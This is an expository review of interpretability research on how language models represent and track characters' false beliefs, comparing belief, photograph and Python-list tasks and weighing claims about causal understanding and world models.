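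The same push also helped with other kinds of questions. It raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% at predicting what mistaken characters would do, and from 64% to 71% on false-belief questions from another collection, ToMi. Mistral's general knowledge scores stayed the same.

### How fragile the character's belief is

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing on twelve Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Probes easily recovered the reader's view from all of them, with 95% accuracy even in the smallest. The character's view was harder to recover, but accuracy was higher in larger models, at around 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. Training a model to be a chatbot also raised accuracy, by up to 29 percentage points in the smaller models. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy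 fell to chance, so memorization doesn't explain the Llama-2 scores.

The researchers then changed the prompt in ways that didn't affect what the character believed. Adding ten random tokens before the statement generally made the character's view harder to read, as did adding an irrelevant statement from another story. Noting that the statement referred to the end of the story didn't help, though they had expected it to. Only stating the character's initial belief outright improved accuracy, and this gives away the answer for characters who miss the swap. Accuracy for the reader's view stayed at about 95% or higher throughout.

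These models therefore represent the facts of a story much more reliably than they represent a character's view of them. This is consistent with the failures on altered stories, where small changes in wording also had large effects, although most of those tests used other models.

Bortoletto and colleagues also corrected many of the models' wrong answers. They averaged the difference between a model's hidden states after right and wrong answers, then added this average to the hidden states while the model answered new questions. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%. The researchers interpret the added vector as the direction for taking someone else's perspective, but it may favor right answers in general, since it also raised scores on control stories in which nothing relevant had changed.

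### One story, token by token

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the steps Llama-3-70B-Instruct takes to find a character's belief when a question calls for it. Probing and steering don't reveal these steps. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

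CausalToM is a set of very simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque. If the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the answer is "beer". For the cup, it is "unknown", because under the prompt's rules characters know only what they did or saw.

The mechanism that Prakash and colleagues found, the lookback, works like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant pins one half of the ticket to a coat and gives the other half to its owner, then matches the two halves to find the coat. In a lookback, one copy of some reference information (the address) sits at an earlier token, next to the information that the model will need (the payload). Another copy (the pointer) goes to the later token that needs the payload. An attention head then matches the two. The weight it gives to each earlier token is proportional to

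exp(*q · k* / √*d*)

where *q* is a list of *d* numbers computed from the pointer and *k* is one computed from that token's address. If the value in the parentheses is 5 for the matching token and 0 for the only other token, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so nearly everything the head retrieves comes from the match.

The numbers on the tickets are ordering IDs, which record whether something came first or second in the story. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. For the question about Bob's bottle, the steps in Llama-3-70B are:

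1. In layers 20–34, the hidden states at "Bob" and "bottle" hold the IDs "first character" and "first object".
2. In layers 33–38, the hidden state at "beer" holds copies of both IDs as an address, with "first drink" as the payload. The state at "coffee" holds "second character", "second object" and "second drink".
3. The words "Bob" and "bottle" in the question pass their IDs to the prompt's last token, the colon after "Answer". There they form a pointer that matches the address at "beer", and an attention head brings back "first drink".
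4. In layers 34–52, the colon holds "first drink", which now serves as a pointer itself.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, this pointer matches the ID at "beer", and an attention head brings back the word. From then on, the colon holds "beer".

So the model first works out which drink it needs by its position in the story, and only then retrieves the word.

### Testing the steps by patching

In the most convincing experiment, Prakash and colleagues copied the hidden state at the colon from one text into the model's run on another, and the model gave an answer that was wrong for both texts. The original text's question was about Carla's cup, so the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink. In the text they copied from, Carla came first and filled her cup with tea, so the correct answer was "tea", the first drink.

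When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of texts, but when they did it between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer". A hidden state that carried the name of a drink could have produced "tea" but not "beer", because "beer" appears nowhere in the tea text. The "beer" answers make sense if the state at those layers carried only "first drink", which means beer in the original story.

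To test the addresses, they used two versions of a story with the sentences in opposite orders. They replaced the hidden states at "beer" and "coffee" with the states at the same words in the other version. This swapped "first" and "second" in the IDs without changing the words. When they did this in layers 33–38, the model's answer switched to the other drink.

Another experiment swapped the IDs at the characters and objects themselves, which the model copies into both the address and the pointer. This had little effect, because both copies changed together and still matched. But when the researchers held the hidden states at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the answer switched. This is hard to explain unless the model makes two copies and matches them.

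These experiments are much stronger evidence than steering because the lookback account predicts a specific, sometimes surprising answer at each group of layers. But they use only stories that the model answered correctly, so they describe how it succeeds, not why it fails elsewhere.

The characters in CausalToM also never hold false beliefs; they either know what a container holds or they don't. Prakash and colleagues therefore ran a smaller set of tests on BigToM, where characters like Noor do hold false beliefs. Llama-3-70B again seemed to use ordering IDs and lookbacks, in similar layers, but the information lay along different directions in the hidden states than in CausalToM.

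### When one character can see the other

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should now answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues found another lookback for this case. The model assigns the sentence about who sees whom its own reference, called the visibility ID. One copy stays at that sentence, and another goes to the tokens of the question.

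The researchers took hidden states from a story in which Bob can see Carla and copied them into a story in which he can't. Copying the states at the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10–23, while copying those at the question did so only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both sets of states were copied together. This gap would be expected if the model were matching two copies in those layers, because changing only one would leave a mismatch.

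The researchers' best guess is that this lookback retrieves Carla's character ID, which would let the model find the drink that goes with Carla when asked about Bob. Blocking attention from the visibility sentence to the earlier text gave results consistent with this guess, but stories with only two characters can't confirm it. Stories with three characters might have helped, but none of the three models could reliably answer questions about them when some characters could see others.

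### Anna's blue cup

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies the conflict between belief and fact that CausalToM leaves out. A typical text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model should continue "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue", and "In fact the cup is" with "red". If the text ends with just "The cup is", models usually answer with the real color.

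Steele and colleagues argue that a model keeps the colors apart by storing both in the same way and choosing between them only when the question arrives, rather than by storing "blue" with a label that marks it as Anna's belief. They call the part of the internal state that holds a color the value slot, and the part that chooses between colors the router.

They located both with distributed alignment search, a kind of activation patching that learns which part of a hidden state to swap. If *h* is the model's hidden state for a text about a blue cup and *h′* is the one for a red cup, the swap produces

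*h* + *RRᵀ*(*h′* − *h*)

The columns of *R* are a few perpendicular directions, and *RRᵀ* keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. For example, if *h* is (3, 1), *h′* is (5, 4) and the only direction is the second axis, the swap changes *h* to (3, 4). The search adjusts the directions, but not the language model, to make "red" as probable as possible after the swap. The chosen directions span a subspace, which the researchers then test on new texts. The subspaces for beliefs had eight dimensions, while the hidden states had several thousand.

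### Stated beliefs, inferred beliefs and facts

A text can state a character's belief or leave the model to infer it. If Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it, the model should infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to control answers about stated beliefs and another to control answers about inferred beliefs, then tested each on the other kind of belief. A transfer score of 1 means the subspace controlled the new answers as well as those it was trained on, and 0 means it did no better than a random subspace.

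In base models, which have had only pretraining, transfer ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 0.89 from inferred to stated beliefs but only 0.47 in the other direction, so chatbot training may separate the two kinds of belief somewhat.

Models arrive at a character's belief differently when the text states it than when they have to infer it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the inferred answer in about 99% of cases. When the belief was stated, adding a clause about who saw what left the answer the same at least 95% of the time.

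The same method showed that the value slot doesn't distinguish beliefs from facts. A subspace trained on questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real cup, and vice versa. Transfer was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. The paper gives the range as 89–95%, which fits OLMo-2 in only one direction. The test also worked with materials instead of colors.

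The result is less surprising than the term "value slot" suggests. The answer to every question is a color, so a subspace that only encoded color words would transfer well between questions. The paper is also inconsistent about where the swap takes place, putting it at the color token in some passages and at the answer in others. If the swap takes place just before the answer, it may simply overwrite the color the model was about to produce.

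### The switch at the question

The router experiment is more informative because it separates choosing which color to report from supplying the color itself. Steele and colleagues took a small part of the hidden state from an unrelated text, such as one in which Ben believes that a bowl is green, and copied it into the last token of the question "The cup is", which followed the text about Anna. Without the change, the model would answer "red". With it, the model should answer "green" if the copied part carried a color, or "blue", Anna's belief, if it carried the choice to answer with a belief.

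The model always answered with the believed color, not the color from the other text. A similar change using a text about a real color made the model answer questions about belief according to the facts. These results held in Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

The belief router and the reality router are mostly separate mechanisms, rather than two settings of one mechanism. Using either router in place of the other produced at most 28% of the usual effect.

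### Models of different sizes

Steele and colleagues report that the ability to infer beliefs from what characters see appears in models between 3 and 7 billion parameters. On stories like the one about Carol, three models with about 3 billion parameters failed and three with 7 billion succeeded. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher when the painter whom Carol saw acted last, so it was partly repeating the last color mentioned.

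This boundary depends on the test. When given four solved examples, a 3B model scored 87% whatever the order, but it still couldn't keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact. On CausalToM, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B got 28% right when the characters couldn't see each other, and 6% when the story specified who could see whom. The chatbot version got 95% and 72%.

Qwen is the only model family on both sides of the boundary, so some of the difference may come from training instead of size. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did better on false-belief stories only if they had also trained on a lot of text. One of the three small models that failed was a Pythia model, and Bortoletto and colleagues note that Pythia trained on much less text than Llama-2.

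### Whether a fitted subspace belongs to the model

Distributed alignment search looks through a very large space for directions that produce a chosen answer. It might find some that change the answer but that the model doesn't normally use. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), cites a stronger version of this concern from Sutter and colleagues: if a search may use any mapping between hidden states and the steps of a proposed algorithm, it can match any network to any algorithm.

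Steele and colleagues limit the search to a few directions at right angles to each other, which rules out the most flexible mappings. They also test each subspace on texts that the search didn't use and compare it with random subspaces. These checks show that the subspaces are unusually good at changing the model's answers, but a direction that the model never normally uses could pass them too.

The more useful control removes the router without replacing it. In OLMo-2-7B, this reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the other router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. The effect was similar in Qwen2.5-7B, though its accuracy on belief questions started at only 60%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect, but this is a weak comparison because a random subspace probably contains little that the model uses. Removing the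 routers also shifted answers toward the competing color, which suggests that it affected the choice between colors and didn't just damage the model.

One control failed in the Qwen models. The researchers copied the belief router into a question that already asked about a belief, which should have left the answer unchanged, but the answer sometimes changed. They think the copied hidden states differed slightly from those the model normally has at such questions. The router they found may therefore only approximate the one the model uses.

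This worry applies much less to Prakash and colleagues' findings, because their main results also held when they swapped entire hidden states, which requires no search for directions.

### Are lookbacks and routers the same mechanism?

Steele and colleagues see the two accounts as compatible. On their view, a lookback computes an inferred belief and puts it in the value slot, while a stated belief goes in directly. The router then selects whether the answer comes from the belief or the facts. The evidence doesn't yet establish that lookbacks and routers are two stages of one mechanism, which is how the companion paper describes them. Steele and colleagues changed the text to show that inferred beliefs depend on who saw what, but they didn't trace the lookbacks inside their own models.

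They also suggest that the router may be similar to a lookback's pointer. If so, copying the belief router into a question should move some heads' attention from "red" to "blue". Nobody has tested this. According to the main paper, such a test of how attention heads match tokens is necessary before treating the router and the pointer as the same.

If the router is a pointer, each color needs an address for it to match. A label marking the color as part of a belief or of reality is a good candidate. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct distinguished the two perfectly from the hidden state at the color word, so the model may store such labels in a part of the hidden state separate from the value slot. The labels and the router would then work together rather than being alternative ways of keeping colors apart.

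Steele and colleagues randomized the order of the belief and the fact, so the router can't be a pointer to the first color mentioned. Such a pointer would have picked the believed color only about half the time. But the router could be a pointer to a character. In the example, Anna is the only character in one text and Ben the only one in the other, so a pointer to the first character would work as well as a pointer to the belief.

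A text in which Anna and Ben disagree about the cup's color would help show whether the router represents only "belief" or points to a particular character, because only a pointer to a character could select between their two colors. The closest existing result comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-14B, which used a different router for questions about what one character thinks another believes than for questions about an ordinary belief. The model's selection is therefore probably more specific than belief or reality.

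## Whether the belief mechanism is specific to minds

If someone photographs Anna's blue cup and then paints the cup red, the photograph still shows a blue cup. The photograph is out of date, as a belief can be, but understanding this doesn't require a theory of mind. A model might therefore pass false-belief tests by tracking which records no longer match the world, without treating people differently from photographs. The lookbacks and routers that seem to handle beliefs might handle any outdated record the same way.

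### False photographs

Deborah Zaitchik turned this comparison into a test for children in 1990. In a version based on the Sally-Anne story, someone photographs the marble in the basket, and Anne moves the marble to the box while the picture develops. The child is then asked where the marble is in the photograph. The events are nearly the same as in the belief task, so a child who passes the photograph task but fails the belief task should have trouble specifically with reasoning about minds.

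*Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2007) reviews studies that compare children's reasoning about beliefs and photographs. In Zaitchik's study, typically developing children found photographs at least as hard as beliefs. Several later studies found that autistic children did better with photographs, which suggested a specific difficulty with beliefs. But that advantage disappeared in a version of the task with a less eye-catching photograph and a more eye-catching current scene.

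The psychologist Josef Perner raised the deeper objection that an outdated photograph isn't false. It correctly shows where the marble was when someone took the picture, whereas Sally has a false belief about where the marble is now. A child could answer the photograph question by remembering the earlier scene, without comparing it with the current one.

### Evidence from brain scans and brain injuries

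In *People thinking about thinking people*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) compared brain responses to stories about beliefs and stories about photographs, looking for a region that responds to beliefs in particular. In one belief story, John tells Emily that his Ford is a Porsche, and she believes him. In one photograph story, the wind blows an apple off a tree after someone has photographed it. They focused on a region at the temporo-parietal junction, where two lobes of the brain meet. In seven people, the scanner's signal there rose by an average of 1.6% for belief stories and 0.7% for photograph stories.

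Stories about what someone wanted produced more activity in the region than descriptions of objects. Descriptions of someone's height or clothes produced no more activity than descriptions of objects, so the region wasn't simply responding to people.

Participants took slightly longer to answer questions about photographs, so Saxe and Kanwisher thought it unlikely that the belief stories were harder. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, objected that the photograph stories' greater difficulty could itself explain the result. When they gave the original stories to 15 people, accuracy was 91% for beliefs and 85% for photographs. Activity in the right temporo-parietal junction falls when people have to hold more in working memory, so the harder photograph stories may have lowered it. This doesn't obviously explain the difference between stories about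 desires and descriptions of people's looks. Mitchell raised a separate doubt in 2008, noting that a similar region responds when people redirect their attention in tasks that have nothing to do with minds.

Studies of brain injury are a closer parallel to removing part of a language model. Apperly and colleagues showed silent videos to 11 people with brain damage. In the videos, a woman looks into two boxes and leaves the room, and a man swaps the boxes. She returns and marks the wrong one, and the viewer can use her mistake to work out where the hidden object is. In the photograph version, the misleading clue is an outdated picture instead of the woman's mark. Perner's objection doesn't apply to this version, because the picture is supposed to show where the object is now.

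Four patients passed both tasks and seven failed both. Three of those who failed had damage around the left temporo-parietal junction, yet they did well on trials that tested memory and self-control without requiring them to reason about a misleading clue. Either reasoning about beliefs depends on a more general process, or people also use their belief mechanism to reason about photographs. The scans suggest that people have some specialization for reasoning about minds, but these patients' injuries didn't impair reasoning about beliefs separately from reasoning about photographs.

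### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, brought the photograph control to language models and added a third task in the programming language Python. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the tests on Gemma-2-27B-it. Each prompt describes a record and a change in the world, then asks about the record:

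| Task | The record is out of date | The record is up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. She would look on Elm Avenue. | Alice sees Bob move the truck. She would look on Juniper Lane. |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it. The picture shows Elm Avenue. | Someone photographs it after the move. The picture shows Juniper Lane. |
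| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1]` changes from R to S. `b[1]` is R. | `b = a`, then `a[1]` changes from R to S. `b[1]` is S. |

The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so later changes to `a` don't affect it. The command `b = a` gives the same list a second name, or alias, so any change shows up under both.

The researchers used activation patching on one attention head at a time, at the last token of the prompt. For example, they could take a head's output from a story in which Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and put it into a story in which she sees the truck move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. The correct answer to both stories is Elm Avenue, so patching a head that carries only the answer should change nothing. Patching a head that carries the fact that Alice's information is out of date should push the model toward Juniper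 Lane, the old location in the second story.

They measured the push with a mediation score:

score = (*L*(predicted) − *L*(original)) with the swap − (*L*(predicted) − *L*(original)) without it

Here *L* is a logit, the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. "Original" is the correct answer to the second story, and "predicted" is the answer the swap should produce. Suppose the swap lowers the logit of the original answer, Elm Avenue, from 20 to 18 and raises that of the predicted answer, Juniper Lane, from 14 to 15. The head's score is then (15 − 18) − (14 − 20) = 3, which means the swap raised Juniper Lane's logit by 3 relative to Elm Avenue's.

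The most influential heads in this test, which Sahin and colleagues call divergence heads, were in layers 29–35 of Qwen's 48 layers. In another test, Alice's information was out of date in both stories (or up to date in both) but the locations were reversed, so only the answer changed. The most influential heads in that test were mostly different ones, in layers 36–46, which retrieve the answer. When both properties changed at once, the sum of a head's scores from the two separate tests had a correlation of 0.98 with its new score across all 1,920 of Qwen's heads, and 0.99 in Gemma.

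The same divergence heads mattered in all three tasks. Across all heads, belief scores had a correlation of 0.76 with photograph scores and 0.87 with Python scores, and photograph and Python scores had a correlation of 0.85. Most heads have little effect, so these figures mainly reflect a few dozen influential ones. The close match with Python would be hard to explain if Qwen had only memorized how stories about mistaken people usually go.

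### Steering beliefs with photographs

Two tasks can use the same heads for different purposes. To test whether the heads carry the same signal in each task, the researchers took the 22 heads most specific to divergence in the belief stories. Each head's direction for a task was the average difference between its output when the record was out of date and when the record was up to date. The researchers added each task's directions to the heads' outputs in all three tasks.

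In belief stories, the directions from beliefs shifted the model toward the wrong answer by 20.9 logits more than random directions did. Directions from photographs shifted it by 23.2 logits and directions from Python by 15.6. The table gives each effect as a percentage of what the task's own directions achieved:

| Prompts | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Python directions |
|---|---|---|---|
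| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The top row is strong evidence for a shared signal, but transfer to the other tasks was much weaker, so the heads probably also carry task-specific information. The researchers computed each task's own directions from the same prompts they tested them on, which may have inflated the 100% figures and made transfer look somewhat worse than it was.

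A shift of 20.9 logits multiplies the odds of an answer by more than a billion, but the model may have favored the other answer by an even larger margin, in which case its answer would stay the same. In a related experiment, an average shift of 13.5 logits on false-belief questions reduced accuracy only from 97% to 94%. The logit figures are therefore more useful for comparing directions than for judging how often the answers changed.

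That experiment changed the hidden state after layer 41, just before a group of 26 retrieval heads. When the researchers removed the signal for an outdated belief, most of the attention these heads gave to the two locations moved from the old one to the current one. Adding the signal had the opposite effect. Undoing the change to what the heads were searching for reversed 21% of the shift in false-belief answers and 58% in true-belief answers. The signal therefore works partly by directing the retrieval heads to a location, but it must also affect the answer in other ways.

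### What the divergence heads track

In every story, the outdated answer was the location mentioned first, so the divergence heads might just mark "first location". Sahin and colleagues tested this with Python programs, where they could vary position independently. In a representational similarity analysis of 144 programs, the heads' outputs correlated at 0.85 with whether the list was a copy or an alias, and at most 0.21 with measures of position. They also matched the position of the correct answer in each pair of programs, and swapping the heads' outputs was still about 90% to 99% as effective as without the matching.

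"Divergence" may still be a misleading name. A copied list can differ from the original overall but agree with it on the element in question. In such cases, the heads' outputs seemed to depend on whether the list was a copy, not on whether that element had changed. This result is tentative because the element's position correlated even more strongly with the outputs. The original list also changed somewhere in each program, so a head that only marks separate copies would look the same as one that detects a mismatch with the world.

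Perner's objection also applies here, because a copied list, like an old photograph, isn't wrong about anything. The heads that the three tasks share may just select an earlier value or the current one, which would be enough to answer the Sally-Anne question without representing any record as false.

### Belief heads in training

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Mechanist*, that some attention heads are dedicated to beliefs. Mechanist is an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other models. It gave Pythia-1B, a small open model, texts such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles" and then asked either what James thinks or where the final really is. Removing one attention head in an early layer reduced accuracy on the belief questions from 86% to 34%, but on the factual questions only from 78% to 71%. Removing three other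 heads reduced accuracy on the factual questions to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100%.

These heads clearly have different functions, but the experiment doesn't show that either function concerns minds. The text states James's belief outright, so a head could produce the right answer by copying claims from the text. The same head might be just as important after "The poster says the final is in Los Angeles". Wang and colleagues checked that removing the heads barely affected the model's predictions of ordinary text, but they didn't test posters, photographs or code.

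The order in which the skills appear during training also suggests that reporting a stated belief is simpler than inferring one. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B could report stated beliefs well. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Pythia models of every size stayed at chance on stories that required them to infer a belief. OLMo 2 7B and 13B did better than chance, but only late in pretraining. The heads that Wang and colleagues found may therefore serve a different skill from those that Sahin and colleagues found, in which case the two findings don't conflict.

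OLMo 2 13B learned to report where an object was at the start and end of a story before it learned to infer false beliefs. This order doesn't show whether the belief mechanism is specific to minds, because a mechanism dedicated to minds and a general one for choosing between an old and a current location would both need those facts first.

In the story about the wine, Marta moves the bottle herself, so she must know where it is. But when asked where Marta "thinks" it is, OLMo 2 13B wrongly favored the old location, and did so more strongly if David had missed the move. This would be expected if the model had a signal that shows some information is out of date but not whose it is. Nobody has yet looked for divergence heads in this model, so the connection to them is speculative.

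The word "thinks" also skews models' answers. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models and found that the word made them better at false beliefs but worse at true ones. In OLMo 2, this pattern appeared during pretraining. The researchers also extracted a direction for "think" from the models' internal states and found that steering with it caused this behavior.

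This effect is specific to language about minds, but it looks more like a verbal habit than an understanding of minds. So a mechanism that responds only to beliefs would not be enough to show that a model understands them. Sahin and colleagues couldn't have detected this habit in their experiments, because they asked where Alice would go or what Jennifer would say, not what either of them thinks.

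### Does a general mechanism rule out belief attribution?

It is tempting to conclude from Sahin and colleagues' results that Qwen doesn't attribute beliefs at all:

1. The heads that produce Qwen's answers about beliefs also produce its answers about photographs and Python lists.
2. Answering questions about photographs and Python lists doesn't require attributing beliefs.
3. Therefore, Qwen answers questions about beliefs without attributing any.

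The conclusion doesn't follow, because a shared component can be one part of a larger process. An accountant working out a tax bill is still working out tax, even though the same arithmetic can be used to split a restaurant bill. People also need general abilities to pass false-belief tests. Saxe (2006) points out in *The neuroscience of theory of mind* that a child must understand the story and keep track of its events in working memory, so a mechanism dedicated to other minds would not be enough on its own. Whether people have such a mechanism in addition to these general abilities is an open question.

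The same question is open for Qwen. The experiments changed the model's internal states only at the last token of the prompt. By then, Qwen may already have inferred that Alice was out of sight when the truck moved. The other tasks depend instead on when someone took the photograph or whether the code says `copy`. If Qwen has a mechanism for inferring what people can see, it probably acts earlier in the text, which these experiments didn't test. The lookback for who can see whom may be part of such a mechanism. Sahin and colleagues leave open both belief-specific circuits and the possibility that the models reason about minds.

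Their results weaken the argument that any model passing the test must be attributing a false belief, because choosing between an old and a current value may be enough to answer correctly. This is a reason to doubt that the classic stories show belief attribution in Qwen, but it isn't evidence that Qwen lacks the ability. The tests also covered only three simple story templates and two models from 2024.

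A better test would use the fact that beliefs, unlike photographs, combine with desires to produce actions. If Alice thinks Bob's taco truck is on Elm Avenue, she will go there if she wants tacos, but she will take another street if she wants to avoid Bob. In Sahin and colleagues' stories, the characters always want to find the object or describe it correctly, so the right answer is always the content of their belief. A model could get every answer right by reading out the old value, as it would for a photograph.

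Researchers could keep Alice's belief the same and change what she wants. If the model's answer about where she would go changed correctly with her desire, and still depended partly on the signal from the divergence heads, the model would be using an outdated record as a belief. This would be true even though the same heads also help it read Python, because the way the model uses the record to predict what Alice will do makes it a belief. Nobody has yet run this experiment on the divergence heads.

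## From representation and test success to causal understanding

If Qwen passed the proposed test with Alice and the taco truck, researchers could say that a signal inside the model causes its answers about her, but not that Qwen understands how a belief causes someone to choose one street over another. The word "causal" fits both claims, so evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other.

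### Three meanings of "causal"

People who describe a model in causal terms may mean any of these:

- An internal state causes the output, so changing the state changes the answer in the predicted way.
- The model represents what causes what in the world, for example that seeing an object move changes a person's belief about where it is.
- The model can answer questions about interventions, such as what Noor would believe if someone told her about the almond milk, and about cases that never happened, such as what she would have believed if she had seen the swap.

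A system can meet the first description without meeting the other two. Suppose an engineer connects a barometer to a bell that rings whenever the needle falls below a mark. The needle's position makes the bell ring, and it also carries information about the weather, because air pressure usually falls before a storm. But nothing in the alarm represents what causes storms. Pushing the needle down by hand would ring the bell even under a clear sky, and nobody could use the alarm to find out whether pushing the needle brings rain.

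Activation patching replaces a model's internal state with one from another run. A successful swap shows that the state affects the output, but it does not show that the model knows what makes a cup red.

Correct answers about interventions can also mislead. The warning that a kettle left on the stove will boil dry appears on many web pages, so a model could repeat it without understanding heat or water. A good test needs situations that the training text is unlikely to cover.

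### The argument in full

The argument from findings like Bowman's to understanding needs several premises:

1. The structure of a model's internal states matches the structure of some part of the world.
2. Simple word statistics, such as which words appear near each other, don't explain the match.
3. The model uses this structure to produce its answers.
4. The structure leads to correct answers even when the situation changes in unfamiliar ways.
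5. A system that meets these conditions has a rudimentary understanding of that part of the world.
6. The model therefore has such an understanding.

The word "simple" in premise 2 is important because a text-only model learns everything from patterns in text, which are word statistics in a broad sense. Premise 5 is a claim about what understanding is, and no experiment on a model can establish it.

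The color evidence gives only weak support to most of these premises. Models' representations of color do resemble human color perception, but loosely, and in newer models the resemblance weakens in the layers closer to the output. FastText matches human color perception almost as well as BERT does, so fairly simple statistics explain much of the resemblance.

Neither Abdou and colleagues nor Loyola and colleagues tested whether a model uses its arrangement of color words by changing that arrangement and checking whether the model's answers changed. Steele and colleagues did swap colors inside models, which shows that the models use a state that distinguishes red from blue, but not that they use the fact that red is closer to orange than to blue. To test that, researchers could move the hidden state for "teal" toward yellow, then ask the model whether teal looks more like lime or navy.

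GPT-3's color naming in the rotated worlds is some evidence that a model can handle a changed situation. But the experiment examined only GPT-3's answers, so it doesn't show whether those answers depended on the model's internal arrangement of colors.

Even a perfect match with a color space would capture only similarity, which isn't a causal relation. A color space shows that pink is near red, but not that adding white paint to red paint makes pink, or that a red shirt looks almost black under blue light. Causal understanding of color would also require knowledge of such effects.

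Belief attribution is better evidence of causal understanding than color geometry, partly because it involves cause and effect. Noor's belief would change if she saw the coworker swap the milk, so a model that tracks what she saw is tracking a cause of her belief. Patching shows that models use this kind of information to answer questions about short, simple stories. Simple word statistics are an unlikely explanation, since the same attention heads also help Qwen with photographs and Python lists.

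The weakest premise in the argument for belief attribution is the one about changed situations. GPT-4 passed most of Kosinski's stories but usually failed when the container in the story was transparent. GPT-5 later adapted well to opponents in games, but that experiment recorded only its choices, not how it made them.

### Statistical patterns and causal concepts

Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, argue that human understanding depends on concepts, by which they mean mental models that include causal knowledge. Concepts let people make analogies, reason about what might have happened, and test their ideas by intervening in the world. They wrote that these were "precisely the abilities lacking in current AI systems", though they granted that larger models showed limited signs of them.

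Their example of success without understanding is BERT's performance on a test of arguments. One argument says that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model has to choose whether the argument assumes that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. BERT came close to human performance on such questions. Researchers then discovered that words like "not" helped predict the right answer, and when they removed this clue, BERT did no better than guessing.

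Mitchell and Krakauer contrast such shortcuts with the history of astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions with a complicated system of circles, Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with a short law of gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as needing little data, using compact models and having clear causal dependencies.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, similarly distinguish instrumental knowledge, which is the ability to perform many tasks well, from worldly knowledge, which requires a world model. They define a world model as a causal abstraction that preserves the structure of real things and processes. They asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When they asked about a sphere and a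 cube, it chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. Calling the ball a sphere can't change the right answer, although the objects' sizes and whether the sphere can roll may affect it.

They call the correspondence in the color findings "often underwhelming", citing a correlation of roughly 0.2. They think the weak result matters because color should be an easy case. Color space has only three dimensions, and people write about color a great deal. If models barely recover color space, they are unlikely to recover something as complicated as how objects move.

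The weak match is a good reason not to conclude much from the color finding, but the comparison with other subjects is less convincing. People may write a lot about color but seldom say which colors look alike, since anyone can see that. They have more reason to write about whether a shelf will hold or why a friend is angry, because the reader may not know. A model could therefore learn more from text about some complicated subjects than about color.

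### Good directions from an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether accurate predictions require an accurate picture of the world. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them, each written as a list of directions such as "north, north, east". They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. The models never received the street map, which has 4,580 intersections.

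One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city. All three gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips, and the first found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the models' directions fitted a single map. Two cars that reach the same corner by different roads and have the same destination can take the same onward routes, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations for both. The researchers counted a turn as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

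| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Same continuations allowed from the same corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | almost 100% | 92% | 5% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% |

The probe scores are a reason for caution about the argument's first premise. A linear probe could read a car's location from the hidden states, yet the models often treated the same location differently depending on how the car got there.

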